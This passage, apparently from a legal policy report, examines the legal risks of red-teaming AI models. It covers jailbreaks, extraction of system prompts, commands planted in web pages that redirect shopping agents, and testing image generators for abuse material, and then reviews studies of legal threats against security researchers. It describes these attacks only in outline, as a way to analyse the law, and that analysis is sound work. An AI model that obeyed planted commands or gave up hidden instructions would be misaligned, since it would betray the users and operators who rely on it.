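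| Extracting hidden instructions | Unsettled | Unsettled | Officials disagree | Often a breach |
| Testing an agent connected to somebody else's system | Depends on that system's owner | Depends on that system's owner | Applies if she breaks a lock | Possible breach of two contracts |

**Prompting a public model.** A researcher who types jailbreak prompts into her own account is using access that the company gave her, and under *Van Buren* her purpose should not matter. Her position changes if a prompt makes the service reveal another customer's conversation, because the company never gave her access to that data. Few lawyers had analysed such cases when *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney) examined the legality of different types of prompt injection, which is text written to make a model disregard its instructions.

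**Testing after a ban.** Suppose the company closes her account and she starts sending prompts from a new one through its API, the interface that lets other software use the model. Under the Copyright Office's reasoning, she is protected from liability under section 1201 because her new login is valid. That reasoning doesn't help her under the CFAA, because having a working password isn't the same as having the owner's permission. If an automatic filter closed the account without explanation, she can argue that the company rejected the account, not her. If its lawyers wrote to her by name, *Power Ventures* is a precedent against her. In Britain, the same letter would be strong evidence that she knew she didn't have permission.

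**Extracting hidden instructions.** Companies usually steer a model by placing a text called a system prompt ahead of each conversation, and they often train the model not to reveal it. If a researcher extracts the prompt, the company can argue that it was like a locked folder on a computer she was otherwise allowed to use. She can answer that she only asked a question through the ordinary channel and that no password stood in the way. The NTIA thought that extracting a system prompt with a jailbreak was circumvention, but the Copyright Office thought it probably wasn't.

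Trade secret law adds another risk, because disclosing a secret can itself be unlawful. American law permits people to discover secrets by reverse engineering but not by improper means such as theft or misrepresentation. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a note by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, reports that no court has definitively decided whether prompt injection is reverse engineering or improper means, though the firm believes existing legal authority favours AI companies. Courts may first decide this in disputes between competitors. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued a rival for allegedly extracting its system prompt. A researcher has better motives than a rival but is more likely to publish the extracted text.

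**Testing a connected agent.** An AI agent takes actions on a user's behalf, such as logging into an online shop and placing an order. The shop's owner has no agreement with the agent's maker, and none with the researcher beyond any terms she accepted as a customer.

In the leading American case, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity under the CFAA in November 2025, after Perplexity did not comply with Amazon's demand to keep its shopping agent off Amazon's site. A trial judge ordered the agent off the site in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit overturned the order on 4 August. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the agent worked inside a browser on the user's computer. It sent screenshots to Perplexity, which sent back directions, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The court therefore held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's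 computers. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) reports that the court treated the agent as "a tool, not a person" and left Amazon free to pursue contract claims. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* adds that the judges limited the ruling to the facts of the case and worried about exposing individual users to criminal liability.

This reasoning helps AI companies more than testers, because a researcher who runs such an agent is the user. She might want to know, for example, whether a shopping agent will obey commands that an attacker has hidden in a product page. She logs in with her own customer account, and the agent obeys a planted command to open another customer's order. The first time, she can say that she didn't intend it. But a convincing report needs a second run, and by then she knows what the agent will do. Under both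 the CFAA and section 1, repeating the test could supply the guilty mind that the first run lacked.

*Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the *Cornell Policy Review*, argues that the CFAA is poorly suited to planted commands because Congress wrote it for people who deliberately enter a system without permission. Somebody who hides text in a web page never enters the victim's computer. The victim's own agent does the damage, using the victim's login. After the Perplexity ruling, a prosecutor could argue that the person whose words directed the agent was its real user, and a defence lawyer could reply that the connection came from the victim's browser. The researcher can avoid most of this legal uncertainty by building a mock shop with invented customers. She would still be bound by the agent maker's terms, and her results would not show whether the real shop's defences would have stopped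 the attack.

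## Testing AI for output that is illegal to possess

Researchers can test a shopping agent with invented customers, but using an invented child gives them much less legal protection when they test whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material. In Britain, and often in the United States, it is a crime to make or keep a realistic sexual image of a child even if the child doesn't exist. The direct way to test a safeguard is to try to get past it, and a tester who succeeds has made such an image. Knowing what the image was is usually enough to make her liable, whereas under most laws on sharing information, liability depends on what she intended or expected others to do.

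There is a strong case for testing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces abuse images online, assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

### The American offences

Two federal statutes matter most to a tester.

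| Statute | Images covered | Acts covered | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 2252A | Photographs of real children, computer images indistinguishable from them, and images altered to show an identifiable child | Mainly receiving, distributing and possessing | Fewer than three images, promptly destroyed or reported (possession only); no real child used (not for altered images of an identifiable child) |
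| 18 U.S.C. 1466A | Obscene images of any kind, including drawings, whether or not the child exists | Producing, receiving, distributing and possessing | Fewer than three images, promptly destroyed or reported (possession only) |

Both statutes require knowledge. Someone who comes across such an image during an unrelated test did not knowingly produce it, and the defence for fewer than three images protects her if she acts quickly and lets nobody but the police see them. A tester who sets out to get one acts knowingly, and a useful test takes many attempts. The small-number defence does not apply to producing an obscene image, which carries at least five years in prison. Both statutes punish attempts, so a tester might be at risk even if the safeguards block the image, though she could argue that she was hoping for a refusal.

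The defence that no real child was used comes from a constitutional dispute. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual images because producing them abused nobody, and Congress replaced it the following year with a narrower law, according to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The defence is less reliable for AI images because image generators learn from photographs, and some training sets have contained real abuse images. A prosecutor could therefore argue that real children were used, and a tester who doesn't know what is in the training data cannot be sure of defeating that argument. If the image shows an identifiable child, she cannot use the defence. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, points out in Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* that manipulating a real child's picture to make such an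 image has been a federal crime for about 30 years.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin narrowed the obscenity statute slightly when he dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images. He ruled that the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material at home. He let the charge of producing the images stand, and the government appealed the dismissal. The ruling would do little to protect an employee testing a model at the office.

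Dozens of states also have laws on AI-generated abuse material. Stanford CIS (2025) expected federal agencies to leave these laws alone because the presidential order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but a state exemption does not bind federal prosecutors.

### Reporting and keeping the evidence

Online service providers that learn of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. Since 2024 they have had to keep what they report for a year instead of 90 days. A large provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure.

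These duties suit a company that finds a customer's upload, but it is unclear whether they apply to an image its own staff produced in a test. If they do, each successful test obliges the company to report its own employee's work and then store the result. An independent researcher has no duty to report, but she also has no right to keep the evidence, because her defence depends on getting rid of it. If she attaches the image to a bug report, she has distributed it, and forms for reporting AI flaws often give no advice on this. She can safely send only a description, and the company cannot use it to reproduce the flaw without running the same legal risk.

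### What developers do instead

Most developers therefore test indirectly. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes a rule of thumb from Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology, that a model able to depict both children and naked adults should be presumed able to combine the two. A tester can check each ability lawfully. These checks measure what the model has learned, but a company also needs to know whether its filters would stop a determined user. A well-guarded model could therefore fail Thorn's test, and a dangerous one could pass.

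Developers can also remove one of the two concepts from the training data. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from a harmless test of this approach. Her team automatically filtered out about 94% of the training images of a concept such as children, and the model could still produce a child wearing glasses. Glasses are common in photographs, so this does not prove that a filtered model could produce abuse images, but it makes filtering alone hard to rely on. Filtering also does not stop users from downloading a model and retraining it on their own material.

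Kale, Portnoff and colleagues at Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University list 15 open problems in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*. They note that no public benchmark exists for detecting requests for abuse images, and that the prompts testers write may not resemble what offenders type. Known techniques for checking whether a model was trained on abuse images rely on prompting it for them, which is illegal in the United States. They call for audits that need no images, such as examining a model's internals for the ability to combine the two concepts that make up such images, but researchers have barely begun to explore this approach.

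Some organisations leave the forbidden step to an authorised partner. Thorn's engineers do this when one of their own models performs badly, then have to wait for the partner's feedback. One of them, David Rust-Smith, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming if it could, "but we don't, because there's so much uncertainty" about which parts are legally risky. This is unusually direct evidence of a chilling effect, since he names both the work and the reason for not doing it, but it is one engineer's account. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but did not explain how. Tests that produce only text are less risky, because the two federal statutes cover images.

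### Pfefferkorn's proposal and the Grok scandal

Pfefferkorn has argued since at least 2025 that Congress should pass a narrow safe harbour so that companies can test their models for abuse material without fear of prosecution. Mithani reports that Pfefferkorn also considered three alternatives. The Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute testers, like its 2022 policy on computer security research, or the president could issue an order, but a later administration could withdraw either. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but this would not scale.

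Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Lawfare, the French non-profit AI Forensics estimated that 53% of the images Grok generated contained people in minimal clothing, and that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. State attorneys general demanded immediate safeguards, and in March three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, alleging that Grok had turned photos of them into abuse material (Miller 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors*).

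In a *New York Times* essay summarised by Newser, Pfefferkorn asked Congress to hold immediate hearings and start work on the safe harbour. She noted that the Justice Department had protected computer security researchers only after major hacks by Russian adversaries, and saw the same delay happening with AI.

Grok is weaker evidence for her case than it seems. The Pixel Envy blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI is much interested in a safer model. Most of the people Grok undressed were adults, so an employee could have found the main problem by uploading a photo of a consenting colleague, without risking a violation of child abuse law. Legal risk may well explain why companies know too little about the worst outputs, but it does not explain why xAI released a feature that would have failed such an easy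 test.

In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks the states for similar protection, in the form of a safe harbour for good-faith prevention work. It also asks them to clarify when an attempt to create abuse material is a crime. Without the safe harbour, a clearer offence of attempt would make a tester's failed prompts easier to prosecute.

### The Crime and Policing Act 2026

In Britain, a person charged with possessing an abuse image can offer the defence that they had a legitimate reason. The offence of making an abuse image has no such general defence, and generating an image counts as making it. In November 2025, before the Grok scandal, the government proposed a defence for authorised testers. The minister, Lord Hanson, told the House of Lords that without it they could be prosecuted for images created during testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill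 Debate* (2025).

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does not itself protect testers, but section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that provide defences for people the Secretary of State has authorised. The section took effect on 29 June 2026 only as a power to make those regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. A tester is protected once the regulations exist, she has authorisation and she keeps to its terms.

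The Act does not say who may be authorised. The UK government's announcement of the plan, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers, and its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) adds that officials could also do the testing. A university researcher could presumably apply but has no right to an authorisation. The Act also leaves the conditions to ministers, who may change or withdraw an authorisation, charge fees to recover their costs and make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) describes a planned expert group that would protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and look after testers' wellbeing.

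The defence can cover making, possessing and sharing abuse images, as well as offences involving extreme pornography and intimate images of adults, so an authorised tester could send her evidence to the developer if the regulations allow it. The defence does not cover section 58 of the Terrorism Act, so it would not protect the researcher who saved a chatbot's instructions for a nerve agent. Ministers can amend the list of offences, but only by changing what counts as a relevant offence for this kind of testing.

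The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. In the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Home Office promised that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The wording mostly supports this, because ordinary image models are not made to create such images. Safety testers have less protection, because retraining a model to find out how easily a user could turn it into a generator may count as adapting one. "Thing" includes electronic information, so a saved file of prompts that defeat a safeguard might also count as a generator.

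She could try to prove that she acted to prevent crime, a defence open to anyone charged with this offence, but she would be using it after her arrest. In late August 2026, the official text still listed the offence as not yet in force. If ministers bring it into force before they authorise any testers, crime prevention will be the main defence available to people who examine generators seized from offenders or found online.

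According to Mondaq, European Union negotiators also agreed provisionally in June 2026 to make it a crime to design or adapt AI systems for this purpose, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Daniel Jackson, a British defence lawyer quoted in the same article, expects the line between legitimate and criminal systems to blur as models develop.

### Arguments against a defence

One objection to protecting testers is that offenders would claim to be testers. Pfefferkorn would therefore protect only people whom a company employs or contracts to do the work. British prior authorisation goes further, because a jury need only decide whether the defendant had a minister's permission, without guessing at his motives. Both approaches exclude outsiders, who often find what companies miss. An independent researcher who finds that a public image generator produces abuse material would remain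 exposed to prosecution.

Testing might also harm victims. Offenders have tuned models to reproduce particular children, and the Home Office factsheet mentions a web page linking to models of 128 named victims. A new image of one of them harms that person even if a researcher made it. Vicky Lankester, a lawyer quoted in the same article as Jackson, argues that a wholly synthetic child cannot be harmed and that the law should distinguish such images from photographs. Her argument is sound if the child in the image resembles nobody, but a tester can't easily know that. Rules could forbid prompts about real people and let software assess the output so that staff seldom see it. Kale and colleagues doubt that testing can be fully automated, because offenders keep finding new ways around safeguards, and warn of trauma among the people who do the remaining work.

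Every successful test also creates an image that could leak, which is a good reason to test on isolated computers and delete the results quickly. The risk does not justify forbidding tests, because an untested public model can produce far more images than a laboratory, and nobody can delete those that users have saved. American lawmakers who write a safe harbour would have to decide whether the one-year preservation rule applies to test results, because it would prevent quick deletion.

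A political objection is that the defence does companies a favour. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that she had met this view in Congress, where some people want to punish large technology firms, not help them. But permission to test need not reduce a company's liability for what it releases. It could even increase that liability, because a company that is allowed to test has a weaker excuse for not knowing what its model can produce. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (2025) reports that the British children's charity NSPCC wants to make testing mandatory. The Act only permits tests, so it will help companies that the law had held back but do little about those that had no interest in testing.

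### Nuclear secrets

Testing a chatbot for nuclear weapons knowledge raises a similar problem, because the secrecy rules of the Atomic Energy Act presumably apply to a weapon design that the chatbot has worked out. The Act calls such information "restricted data", which also includes methods of producing fuel for weapons. Passing it on can bring life imprisonment if the person intends to harm the United States, and ten years if the person only has reason to believe that it will cause harm. An honest tester is unlikely to meet either condition, but she cannot tell whether the chatbot's answer is accurate, and an official who confirmed it would be giving away a secret.

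Anthropic dealt with this by letting the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, test its models in a top-secret environment from 2024. The agency's experts can recognise a dangerous answer and may lawfully hold one. They gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level its staff could read, which the company used to build a filter that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, such as questions about reactors. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that, in a test on synthetic examples, the filter caught about 95% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

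The company could build the filter without seeing a weapon design. A similar division of labour might work for abuse images, with a body such as NCMEC running the tests and telling the developer only which safeguards failed. But an image generator must be retested after every significant change, and Thorn's engineers already find waiting for a partner slow. An outside researcher has no partner. If a chatbot gives her what looks like a bomb design, she can describe the conversation to the company in general terms, but nobody she can lawfully ask will tell her whether she has found a real problem.

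## What studies of computer security researchers have found

Computer security researchers have worked under most of these laws for decades, so their experience is the best evidence of whether the laws deter honest testing. For a long time that evidence consisted mainly of famous cases, such as Edward Felten's team withdrawing a paper on music watermarks in 2001. In 2014 the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, told the US Copyright Office that campaigners had offered very little proof that the ban on circumvention made researchers give up good-faith tests. It added that almost all software companies already had careful procedures for working with outsiders who find vulnerabilities. Four studies have since gathered evidence from researchers themselves, and one also checked the claim about companies' procedures.

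### Asking companies for permission

*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) describes what happened when four security researchers asked 75 makers of consumer electronics and software for permission to test their products. Two were professors and two worked independently, one in the United States and one in the European Union. They emailed a manager at each company, asking to evaluate, alter and possibly circumvent the security of a popular product. Most companies that ignored the email then received a registered letter addressed to their chief lawyer, although the American independent researcher sent no letters.

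Fifteen companies agreed and five refused. Ten began a conversation but never gave a decision. Another six dropped out, mostly because they wanted a phone call and the study allowed only written messages. The remaining 39 never answered.

The professors got permission from companies much more often than the independent researchers did. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues found that 13 of 33 companies gave permission to the professors, compared with 2 of 20 for the independents. These figures leave out six abandoned exchanges and 16 unanswered requests that had no follow-up letter. If every request is counted, the figures are 13 of 38 and 2 of 37.

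Of the companies that gave permission, only two attached no conditions, and four fifths wanted advance warning of any findings. Four asked for editorial control over what the researcher published, and two required a non-disclosure agreement. A researcher who accepted such terms would be safer while testing but less free to publish than if she had never asked. One of the five companies that refused did not want to waive its rights under American copyright law.

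The experiment has several weaknesses. The team assigned products to researchers at random, but with only two professors and two independents, the gap between the two groups may partly reflect the individuals. In the final comparison, the professors also had more companies with a public policy on vulnerability reports (15 of 33, against 3 of the independents' 20). Companies with a policy agreed more often, though the difference was not statistically significant. A researcher who took the phone calls would probably have received more permissions. Silence does not mean that a company would sue, since a manager may ignore a stranger's email without thinking about the law. Still, most companies in the study did not reply, although the Alliance had described procedures at almost all companies.

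The team also had trouble finding researchers willing to send the requests. Two academics and one independent researcher agreed to take part, then withdrew. Two of the three feared that companies would retaliate, since they or their staff often dealt with manufacturers and companies funded some of their projects. They were apparently worried about money and access rather than lawsuits, so neither a change in the law nor a promise not to prosecute would have reassured them.

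### How often researchers receive threats

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also surveyed people who had posted on mailing lists about vulnerabilities. They invited 1,369 people and got usable answers from 110 vulnerability researchers. Of these, 22% had received a legal threat because of their research, and two had been defendants in court.

A newer survey found a much higher rate. "Dissent Doe", the pseudonymous journalist behind the website DataBreaches.net, and Zack Whittaker, who writes the newsletter This Week in Security, advertised an online questionnaire between December 2025 and January 2026. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) covers responses from 90 security researchers and 22 journalists. Of these respondents, 77% had received some kind of threat, including threats from criminals. About half of all respondents, and 52% of the researchers, had received a legal threat. Elsewhere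 Doe and Whittaker give the share as 69%, apparently counting only the 86 people who had reported any threat.

Doe and Whittaker believed theirs was the first survey to measure how often security researchers receive legal threats, but they overlooked one from 2017. The rate in their survey was more than twice as high, but differences between the surveys could explain at least part of the gap. Theirs also covered threats to the respondent's employer, and many of its respondents investigate criminal gangs. Its advertisement said that it was about threats, so people who had received them had more reason to answer. The 2017 invitation mentioned only "challenges" facing vulnerability researchers, so that survey is the better guide to how common threats were among researchers in general.

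Even so, only 8% of the people invited in 2017 completed the survey. If none of the others had ever received a threat, the true share would be 24 in 1,369, or about 2%. That is an extreme assumption, and the true share could be above 22% if people who had been through a legal dispute preferred not to discuss it. The range of plausible estimates for 2017 is therefore very wide.

The surveys' results are more similar on how often threats lead to lawsuits. Two of the 24 threatened researchers in the 2017 survey (about 8%) had been defendants in court, and about 8% of those who had received legal threats in the 2026 survey reported a lawsuit. This fits the earlier observation that a company can send a threatening letter for almost nothing but rarely gains from a trial.

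Security researchers tend to face threats after they disclose their findings. In 2018 Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams of the Center for Democracy & Technology published a report based on interviews with 20 security researchers, half of them academics. According to Gizmodo's *New Study Makes Clear Just How Risky It Is*, they found that nearly every documented case of a researcher suffering for her work involved disclosure. A company often learns of a test only when the tester reports it, so a researcher who finds a flaw and keeps quiet runs little risk.

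Reporting a vulnerability privately to the vendor first does not always prevent threats. A public list on attrition.org, *legal threats*, includes the case of Gianni Gnesa, who found vulnerabilities in surveillance cameras from three vendors and reported them privately. One vendor then threatened him, and he withdrew a talk planned for a security conference in October 2015. But some respondents to the 2026 survey who had never been threatened credited their efforts to coordinate disclosure. Others said they stayed anonymous or published under their employer's name.

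### What researchers give up

To find out whether legal worries change behaviour, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked participants how strongly they agreed that each of five reasons had stopped them from studying a product. The reasons were legal concerns, an unpopular product, a lack of data, a lack of computing equipment and the time required. The survey included the four non-legal reasons mainly for comparison, so that participants would not guess what it was about.

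More than 38% agreed that legal concerns had stopped them. Strong agreement was one and a half times as common for this reason as for the other reasons on average, and strong disagreement was also slightly more common, at 40 of the 110 participants. Legal risk seems to deter some researchers strongly and others not at all, so an average would describe few of them well.

A separate question produced a lower figure. About half of the participants had feared legal action at some point, and 53% of those had dropped or changed a project because of that fear, which is roughly a quarter of everyone surveyed. However, a quarter of the people who had never feared legal action still agreed that legal concerns had kept them away from a product. Some may have answered carelessly, but a researcher who avoids every company known for suing may truthfully report no fear.

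In the 2026 survey, 44% said that fear of threats had affected their research or reporting, but the question did not distinguish legal threats from threats by criminals. Of those who had received legal threats, 63% had never retracted or changed work because of one. Threats from criminals, including death threats, had even less effect, and 85% of the researchers who received them did not change or retract their findings. The comparison is rough because the 63% figure includes journalists.

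There are plausible reasons why a lawyer's letter would have more effect than a death threat. Only six of the 25 people who received threats of violence considered them credible. A letter from a company's lawyers is usually credible enough to need an answer, and the recipient may not be the one who decides how to reply. Several respondents said their employer had chosen to retract because it did not want to risk a lawsuit. Others gave in because they had no employer or lawyer to support them.

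Asking researchers about retraction also does not detect research they never began. A researcher can truthfully say that no threat ever changed one of her papers, even if she avoids studying products whose makers sue.

Interviews are better at uncovering such decisions. Park and Thomas's study is the most detailed of the four. They talked to their 36 researchers about 130 projects and incidents spanning more than three decades, and also interviewed eight professionals who between them had helped thousands of researchers. The interviews took 54 hours and ended in January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), an account by the advocacy group disclose.io. Participants described abandoning projects, withholding findings and staying out of whole areas of research. One said of a conference talk, "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that."

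Some researchers faced consequences more serious than a lost talk. Pisaniello and colleagues quote a graduate student who was so afraid of a lawsuit that they stopped eating and lost weight. *Above the Parapets* reports that more than one participant went to prison after convictions that courts later overturned.

Other participants carried on. Some felt a duty to report vulnerabilities they had found by accident, because leaving them unfixed would endanger other people. In the 2017 survey, a researcher who believed a threat was meant to silence him spoke out instead, and others published anonymously or passed their data to a journalist. The public still benefited from this work, but anonymous authors get no credit and companies cannot easily ask them questions.

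Some restraint may be good for the public. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* reports that Hall and Adams's interviewees identified themselves to the owners of networks they scanned and collected little or no data. They tried not to get into computers they had no permission to use, much as the CFAA requires. For ethical reasons, they also turned down some projects and kept some tools to themselves. This care is not clearly a benefit of the law. The interviewees gave several motives for it, including a wish not to harm third parties or their own reputations, and they might well have behaved the same way under a milder law.

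### Stockpiled vulnerabilities

A researcher who finds a vulnerability but is afraid to report it may keep it to herself, which Park and Thomas call stockpiling. The vendor never learns of the flaw, so users remain exposed. Criminals and governments would pay for what she knows, so she may also become a target for hacking, bribery or blackmail.

Three of Park and Thomas's participants said they had received offers of large sums for their stockpiles and their silence, and in some cases they could not tell who the buyer was. One did not sell but admitted considering it, because the money could have moved their whole family to a better neighbourhood.

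The 2017 survey contains independent evidence of the same behaviour. One participant wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade", and another had destroyed their notes, which means nobody can steal them. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also cite research by the think tank RAND, which put the average life of a zero-day vulnerability at 6.9 years. If that holds for stockpiled flaws, a buyer could use one for years before anybody fixed it.

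*Above the Parapets* describes stockpiling as happening "at scale", but the evidence does not support this. Nobody has counted how many researchers do it or how many vulnerabilities they hold. Three offers among 36 people is a high number, but Park and Thomas had looked for people with experience of legal risk, who are more likely than most to have unreported findings. The story may also have been exaggerated in retelling, and outsiders cannot check it because the participants are anonymous.

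The harm from each stockpiled flaw depends on who else finds it, and AI tools are changing this. *Above the Parapets* reports that Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos model is used to search for vulnerabilities, had found 1,596 in 281 open-source projects. Only 97 of the flaws had a patch at the time. Where developers have more reports than they can handle, withholding one more may do little harm. But attackers with similar tools are also more likely to rediscover a flaw that a researcher has kept secret out of fear, which leaves the vendor less time to fix it.

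### The laws researchers worry about

Park and Thomas's participants named contract law far more often than any other area of law, because much of their work may break the terms of service of the systems they study. The CFAA came next, followed by US copyright law, defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. The order partly reflects who took part, since people working in the United States have little reason to mention the British Act.

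Eight years earlier, Hall and Adams had found more concern about copyright law. Gizmodo reports that nearly half of their interviewees considered it a significant legal risk. Most could recognise when a project might involve the ban on circumvention, but few knew what they could do if it did. Some avoided any product that required them to accept terms of service because they believed a breach might be a crime under the CFAA, while others thought the terms were unenforceable and kept working.

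The difference between the two studies fits what happened to the law in between. The Copyright Office widened the exemption for security research in 2018, and *Van Buren* limited the CFAA in 2021, but no comparable change made contracts less restrictive. The change in order does not prove that the reforms worked, because the groups were small and the interviewers recruited them differently. Pisaniello and colleagues report that the copyright exemption does not fully reassure researchers, and that people doubt that improvements will last when they depend on informal decisions or nonbinding guidance.

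Researchers can also overestimate or underestimate their legal risk. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2018), announcing a public discussion with a senior Justice Department lawyer, remarked that chilling effects had reached "near-mythical status". Hall and Adams found misperceptions about legal barriers in their interviews. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* disputes a popular belief that *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's 2022 policy removed most of the risk.

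Good legal advice could correct such mistakes, but it seems unevenly available. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues suspected that companies treated their professors better partly because a university's lawyers would defend them. Park and Thomas's participants reported more bad experiences with university lawyers than good ones, and those who had worked in both universities and companies generally felt better protected in companies. Both findings could be true, because a vendor may hesitate to challenge a university that would in fact have given way. Participants who hired their own lawyers were mostly very satisfied, and one lawyer told the interviewers that simply appearing on a researcher's behalf often made a vendor back down.

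### Who took part and who is missing

| Study | Participants | Recruitment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | 110 vulnerability researchers | Emails to 1,369 people from security mailing lists | 22% had received legal threats; 38% had avoided a product over legal concerns |
| Hall and Adams | 20 security researchers | Interviewees suggested others | Nearly half saw copyright law as a significant risk |
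| Doe and Whittaker | 90 researchers and 22 journalists | Open link on websites and social media | About half had received legal threats; 37% of those had changed or retracted work |
| Park and Thomas | 36 researchers and 8 professionals who help them | Included a public call for people with experience of legal risk | Abandoned projects, withheld findings and stockpiles |

None of these groups is a random sample. Park called for interviewees who had experienced legal risks under American or British law, whether the experience was good or bad, and even if they had only had to think hard about the risk. That is a sensible way to learn how researchers deal with legal trouble, but it cannot show what share of them face it. Pisaniello and colleagues say their data do not allow quantitative comparison.

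These studies probably missed the people who were most deterred, because someone who left security research after a threat may no longer read the mailing lists or websites where the studies recruited. This makes the deterrent effect look smaller, but people with grievances tend to volunteer, which makes it look larger, and nobody knows which error is greater.

Several of the people who ran these studies had a stake in the subject. The Center for Democracy & Technology was already campaigning for legal reform when it published Hall and Adams's report, together with a statement supporting security research signed by nearly 60 people. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier was one of them, as he noted in Schneier on Security's *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research* (2018). Either Doe or Whittaker received a legal threat while their survey was open. But they reported that most people did not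 change their work, which weakens the case for a strong chilling effect, and this openness makes the rest of their survey more credible.

More seriously, none of the studies compares researchers under a strict law with similar researchers under a milder one. The permission experiment did compare groups, but it measured how companies behaved. The 2017 survey offers a partial substitute because it also covered other reasons, and legal concerns strongly held back more people than a lack of time or equipment did. It does not show what those people would have done without the law. The study of China's 2021 rules followed the same vendors before and after the change, but it counted only reports that the rules still allowed.

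A better study could count published vulnerabilities in a type of device before and after the Copyright Office exempted it, and compare the change with that in a type that was not exempted. Another could test whether reports increased more at companies that promised not to sue testers than at similar companies that made no promise. That study would still have to separate the effect of the promise from other changes that companies tend to make at the same time, such as paying for reports.

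### What the rarity of prosecutions can show

Prosecutions of good-faith researchers are rare, and lawsuits against them are uncommon. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has advised prosecutors against charging good-faith research. Researchers who expect to go to prison for an ordinary security test are therefore probably overestimating the risk.

Legal action against researchers is rare, but it does happen. *Research Threats*, a public list kept by disclose.io, includes the case of a German programmer who found that a database belonging to the software company Modern Solution exposed customer data. He reported it with the help of a blogger, and the company denied any vulnerability but took the service offline. He published his findings in June 2021. In 2024 a court fined him €3,000 for unauthorised access to data.

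Court records are also a poor measure of deterrence, because a law that frightened every researcher into stopping would lead to no prosecutions. Prosecutors also have no role in contract disputes, which Park and Thomas's participants mentioned most. The two surveys suggest that about eleven in twelve researchers who receive a legal threat never have to defend a lawsuit, yet some of them withdraw their work.

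### What the growth of bug bounties can show

HackerOne's *The 2018 Hacker Report* (2018) claimed that the bounty platform's registered users had increased tenfold in two years, which one might not expect if the law badly frightened researchers. Companies have also become more willing to hear from them. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (Neef, Schlunke and Hennig, 2025) examined the 40 companies in Germany's main stock index and found that adoption of coordinated disclosure practices rose from 50% in 2023 to over 90% in 2025, with ten new programmes and 25 new contact files on company websites. The few companies that answered a questionnaire named new EU legal duties among their reasons.

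A tenfold increase in accounts may mean a much smaller increase in research, because registering on a platform takes only minutes, while finding a vulnerability requires skill. A contact file lists where to send a report but contains no promise about lawsuits. The German companies are among the country's largest, so they may not be representative. Rivera Pérez, Tjin Tjoen Jin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 security professionals at 15 organisations for *People were not happy when admitting mistakes*, and describe adoption as still uneven, although regulators increasingly require it.

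Bounty hunters worry less about the law. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 159 of them to rate 16 difficulties of their work. Slow or missing replies ranked first, and legal threats ranked second from last, ahead only of language and communication problems. Since these hunters had experience reporting vulnerabilities, this is good evidence that slow or missing replies can be a bigger obstacle than the law.

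But bounty programmes usually give permission to test, so the result may show that permission works. When Akgul and colleagues asked hunters what mattered in choosing a programme, a promise not to sue came fifth of 15 factors, above the programme's reputation. In follow-up interviews, 16 of 24 hunters called programmes without such a promise risky, and six said they would not consider them. Another four avoided only companies that had sued hunters before. Akgul and colleagues acknowledge that the study is also subject to survivor bias, because they could not reach people who wanted to hunt for bugs but never managed to.

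Legal fear could even make the bug bounty market grow. If researchers avoid products whose makers have not invited testing, more of them will test products whose makers have. The total amount of research might then stay the same, but less of it would examine the products of companies least interested in criticism. No study has measured whether this happens.

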